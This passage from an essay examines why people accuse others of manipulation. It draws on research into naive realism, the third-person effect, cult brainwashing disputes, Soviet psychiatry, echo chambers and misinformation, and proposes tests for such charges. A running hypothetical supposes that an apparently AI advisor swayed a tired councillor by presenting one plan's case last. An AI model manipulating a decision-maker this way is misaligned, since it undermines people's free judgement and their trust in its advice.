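Lee Ross and Andrew Ward gave a more general explanation in 1996, which they called naive realism. People assume they see the world as it is, and they expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree. If someone has the information and still disagrees, they conclude that the person is irrational or biased. Ross and Ward illustrated this with an experiment by Elizabeth Newton, in which people tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song and guessed whether a listener would recognise it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but listeners named only 3 of 120 songs. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and didn't take into account that listeners heard only knocking.

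The Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible* reports Ross's view that when opponents meet to talk, each side expects the other to agree once it has heard how things really are, and decides that the other is biased when it doesn't. If the councillor listens patiently to the case for the clinics and still prefers the hospital, her colleague may therefore become more certain that the adviser manipulated her.

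### Messages that work on everyone else

In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison proposed that people generally expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves. *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* supports this with several small experiments and argues that people sometimes act on that expectation, whether or not the message affects its audience. In one of Davison's examples, from the Second World War, Japanese aircraft dropped leaflets on an American unit of black soldiers with white officers, urging the soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. The unit withdrew the next day. Nobody had found any sign that the leaflets affected the soldiers, but Davison suspected that they had affected the officers.

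Later work found that the effect depends on whether people would want the message to persuade them. Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, reanalysed the advertising studies from two earlier reviews. For undesirable messages, people rated the influence on others 0.83 standard deviations higher than the influence on themselves. If both sets of ratings follow normal curves of equal width, the average rating for others is higher than about 80% of the ratings people give themselves. For desirable messages, people rated the influence on themselves 0.47 standard deviations higher than the influence on others.

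Davison recognised that the comparison can't show which estimate is wrong. People may exaggerate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves.

### Counsel or manipulation

Byrnes, who doubts that manipulation has any precise definition, describes a similar pattern. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* calls "counsel" and "manipulation" an emotive conjugation, an idea that comes from Bertrand Russell's joke that I am firm, you are obstinate and he is a pig-headed fool. People tend to call an exchange counsel if it seems good and manipulation if it seems bad. Byrnes adds that they sort their own motives the same way. A desire they are happy about feels like an exercise of free will, while one they are unhappy about feels like an urge that undermines it. The councillor might therefore call her hour with the adviser good counsel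 this year and manipulation in five years if the hospital goes badly.

Byrnes offers no data, but a 2017 experiment by David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers supports the point. They asked Americans how ethical it was for governments to use nudges such as automatic enrolment. Liberals approved more when the example served a liberal policy than a conservative one, and conservatives did the opposite. When the description mentioned no policy or politician, the two groups hardly differed. These people were probably sincere, so an accuser's sincerity is poor evidence that he objects to the method rather than the result.

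### Brainwashing and the Unification Church

In the 1970s, many Western parents believed that new religions had brainwashed their adult children. Kent and Lindquist (2019), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, trace the word to the journalist Edward Hunter, who translated it from Chinese. It referred to programmes of harsh punishment, forced confession, isolation, hard labour and intense study of doctrine. They quote the psychiatrist Robert Lifton's remark that Chinese Communists saw these programmes as morally uplifting, while Westerners saw them as coercive. The Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, recruited people at friendly residential workshops, so critics who accused it of brainwashing were using the word much more broadly than its original meaning.

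The sociologist Eileen Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, describes following more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. An American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), found a similar pattern, with 71% dropping out after the first two days and only 9% eventually joining.

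These figures refute the claim that the workshops were irresistible and their effects irreversible. They don't show that the workshops exploited nobody, since a fraudulent letter is still a fraud if it fools only one reader in ten. Researchers would also need to know how many similar people would have joined after learning about the church in an ordinary setting. In the American study, those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who dropped out late, although their beliefs were no different. Some readers will conclude that recruiters found lonely people easy to exploit, while others will point out that someone with few friends has a good reason to join a friendly group.

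Cult-watching groups nevertheless urged parents to hire a "deprogrammer", sometimes for tens of thousands of pounds or dollars, to kidnap their children and lock them up until they were cured. In 1987, a court convicted a committee member of one British group, FAIR, of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist. In the notation of the reflection criterion, deprogramming is a procedure p that ends only when R(p, x) is the verdict the parents want. Deprogrammers assumed that a convert who still believed had not yet recovered, so nothing he said could count in his favour. They also used isolation and pressure, two of the methods they condemned. Barker notes that converts were more likely than not to leave anyway, and that those who were seized often went back to the movement more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents.

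FAIR and journalists accused Barker of being a member of the church, or of letting it use her. Kent and Lindquist, one of whom had defended the concept of brainwashing in earlier debates, describe scholars on both sides who were paid as expert witnesses, and others who worked with the religions they studied. Such interests are a good reason to check a scholar's figures. The similar count from the United States is a better reply to the accusation than any defense of her motives.

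The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought that his colleagues had rejected brainwashing too quickly. *The Blacklisting of a Concept* (1997) argues that the word had become too charged for scholars to discuss its merits calmly. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), Zablocki rejected the grander claims about brainwashing and presented it as one of several things that make it hard to leave a group. A member stays if what she expects to suffer by leaving, such as the loss of friends or fear of damnation, outweighs what she would gain. On this account, brainwashing makes her expect to suffer more. Zablocki compared her to a battered wife, who may be too frightened to leave and still have free will.

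This version is about staying in a group, not joining one, so the 90% who never joined don't count against it. The number who soon left does suggest that most members found leaving bearable. *The Brainwashing Myth*, an essay by a scholar of religion, objects that the theory is untestable and denies people's free will. The objection about testability is fair against anyone who treats a convert's denial of brainwashing as a symptom of it. It is less fair to Zablocki, since researchers can compare how hard people find it to leave groups that use different methods.

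### Dissent as a symptom

Soviet psychiatrists also attributed dissent to a defect in the speaker instead of answering the argument, although the defect they alleged was illness rather than manipulation. They diagnosed many political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a condition that Andrei Snezhnevsky and his followers in Moscow believed could develop for years without obvious psychosis. Its signs could include "reformist delusions" about how society ought to change. If a dissident insisted that he was well, they took this as a lack of insight into his illness and counted it as a further sign of it.

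In 1969, police in Tashkent arrested Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who had campaigned for the rights of the Crimean Tatars. A panel of psychiatrists there found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where a second panel diagnosed a paranoid development of the personality with reformist ideas, and he remained confined until 1974. After he moved to the United States, American psychiatrists examined him at his own request and found no mental illness.

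One of those psychiatrists, Walter Reich, argued that some of his Soviet colleagues had probably believed their diagnoses. Hardly anyone in the Soviet Union risked so much for a political opinion, so a person who did seemed strange to them. This kind of sincere error is a greater danger to the council than lying, because its members can make it while trying to be fair. It can happen whenever people treat an unusual opinion as evidence of a fault in the person who holds it.

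### Discrediting outsiders in advance

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen described in 2020 how groups protect their beliefs by similar means. He distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear opposing views, from echo chambers, where people may hear many opposing views but have learned to distrust everyone who holds them. Supplying the missing argument can break up an epistemic bubble, but members of an echo chamber will attribute the same argument to the outsider's malice or delusion.

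A leader can strengthen the effect by predicting what outsiders will say. Suppose a religious leader warns members that hostile outsiders will call them brainwashed. One member thinks it equally likely that outsiders are hostile or well-meaning. She expects hostile outsiders always to make the accusation and well-meaning ones to make it half the time. When one outsider makes it, the odds that outsiders are hostile rise from even to 2 to 1, and a second accusation from another outsider raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. Her reasoning is correct given her beliefs, and Nguyen stresses that people in echo chambers may be reasoning well from misplaced trust. A convert whose parents had him kidnapped would have had much stronger evidence for the leader's warning.

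People who warn each other about manipulation can build an echo chamber of their own. If supporters of the clinics agree that the adviser has manipulated everyone who talks to it, they will stop listening to the people who know its arguments best. Nguyen thinks members leave an echo chamber when they come to trust somebody outside it. His example is Derek Black, who grew up as an heir to the American white nationalist movement and abandoned it after repeated dinner invitations from a Jewish fellow student.

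### Misinformation as an explanation

People now often explain political disagreement by saying the other side believes false information. Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi ran four surveys of about 300 people each, two in Britain and two in the United States, to find out who worries most about misinformation. *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* reports that the best predictor of this worry was the belief that others are more vulnerable to misinformation than oneself. PsyPost describes a study in which American voters also thought others were more susceptible to fake news than they were.

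These surveys show who worries about misinformation, but the worry could still be justified. In 2024, *Nature* published two articles that disagreed about whether it is. Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argued that most people see little false content, and that a small group with strong views seeks out most of it. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued that misinformation does serious harm to democracy, and pointed to the false belief that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election.

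Part of the disagreement is about what counts as misinformation. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 how links on Facebook had affected Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. Links that fact-checkers had marked as false lowered it by about 0.05 percentage points per user, while unmarked links that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it by about 2.3 points, mainly because far more people saw them. The most widely seen unmarked link was an accurate newspaper report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination. Misinformation therefore has a much larger estimated effect if the definition includes the unmarked links, but that definition also covers true reports that a sceptic would call evidence.

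### What victims would lose

Abandoning the concept of manipulation because people misuse it would leave real victims without help. David Molko and Tracy Leal, former members of the Unification Church, sued it in California, saying recruiters had hidden the group's identity from them. The lower courts dismissed the case, but in 1988 the state's Supreme Court allowed their fraud claim to proceed. The judges said the claim concerned concealment, so nobody had to decide whether the church's teachings were true.

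However, an ordinary rule against lying would not have been enough for them, because both had stayed after learning who the recruiters were. They argued that by then the church's methods had left them unable to judge freely, and this argument depended on the disputed concept. Deprogrammers had also seized both of them before they left the church, so the church could reply that the deprogrammers had pressured them into their new view of their conversion.

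Domestic abuse shows why a person's own account of a relationship sometimes has to be questioned. Since 2015, controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner has been a crime in England and Wales. Some victims defend the partner who isolates and frightens them. If the police treated every such defence as final, they would give the least help to the victims who were most completely controlled.

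### Checking the charge

The council could have people assess the charge before they know which side it helps. If the transcript called the hospital and the clinics "plan A" and "plan B", readers would still see that the adviser left the case for plan B until the councillor was tired. This works less well for the story of the woman who died, because the story reveals which plan is which. The council could instead write a mirrored transcript, in which the adviser uses the same tactics on behalf of the clinics, and assign the two versions at random. Suppose that 70% of clinic supporters see manipulation when the adviser favours the hospital, and 40% do when the adviser favours the clinics. The 30-point gap comes from which plan the adviser favours. The 40% who object even when the tactics help their own side are much better evidence against the adviser.

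People can also test their own side deliberately. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on capital punishment two studies, one supporting and one opposing the claim that it deters murder. Telling the students to be fair and unbiased made little difference. Telling them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result largely removed their tendency to favour studies they agreed with. The bias blind spot may explain the difference, since people who already think they are fair have little reason to change when told to be fair. A reader who scrutinises both sides equally may still condemn only one, for example if only that side's adviser invented figures.

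An accuser should also have to name the mechanism. "They brainwashed her" is too vague to check, but Barker could test the claim that workshops were irresistible by counting how many attendees joined, and the council can test the claim about tiredness against the times in the transcript. People must be able to recognise the mechanism without looking at the opinion it supposedly produced, otherwise "reformist delusions" would count as one. This rule could miss a subtle exploit that uses a weakness nobody has named yet. A suspicion that can't be made specific may justify a second hearing, but not a finding against the adviser.

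The councillor should also be able to answer the charge. Her bare denial proves little, and neither does a fluent defence of the hospital, because people in the choice-blindness experiments fluently defended opinions they had never expressed. But she might show that she had studied the case for the clinics the week before, when she was rested. Deprogrammers accepted no reply except surrender, so the council should decide in advance which replies would defeat the charge. Her accuser should also show some restraint, because making people doubt their own perception is one of the eight manipulative tactics that Google DeepMind's researchers counted, and a colleague who keeps telling her that she can't trust her own mind may be using it.

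How much proof the council needs should depend on what it will do next. Annulling her vote would require strong evidence. Asking her to hear both cases again after a night's sleep, starting with the clinics, would require much less, since a false charge would take up only an afternoon of her time. Her colleagues would still have to check the patients' records, because the accusation against the adviser doesn't affect their accuracy.
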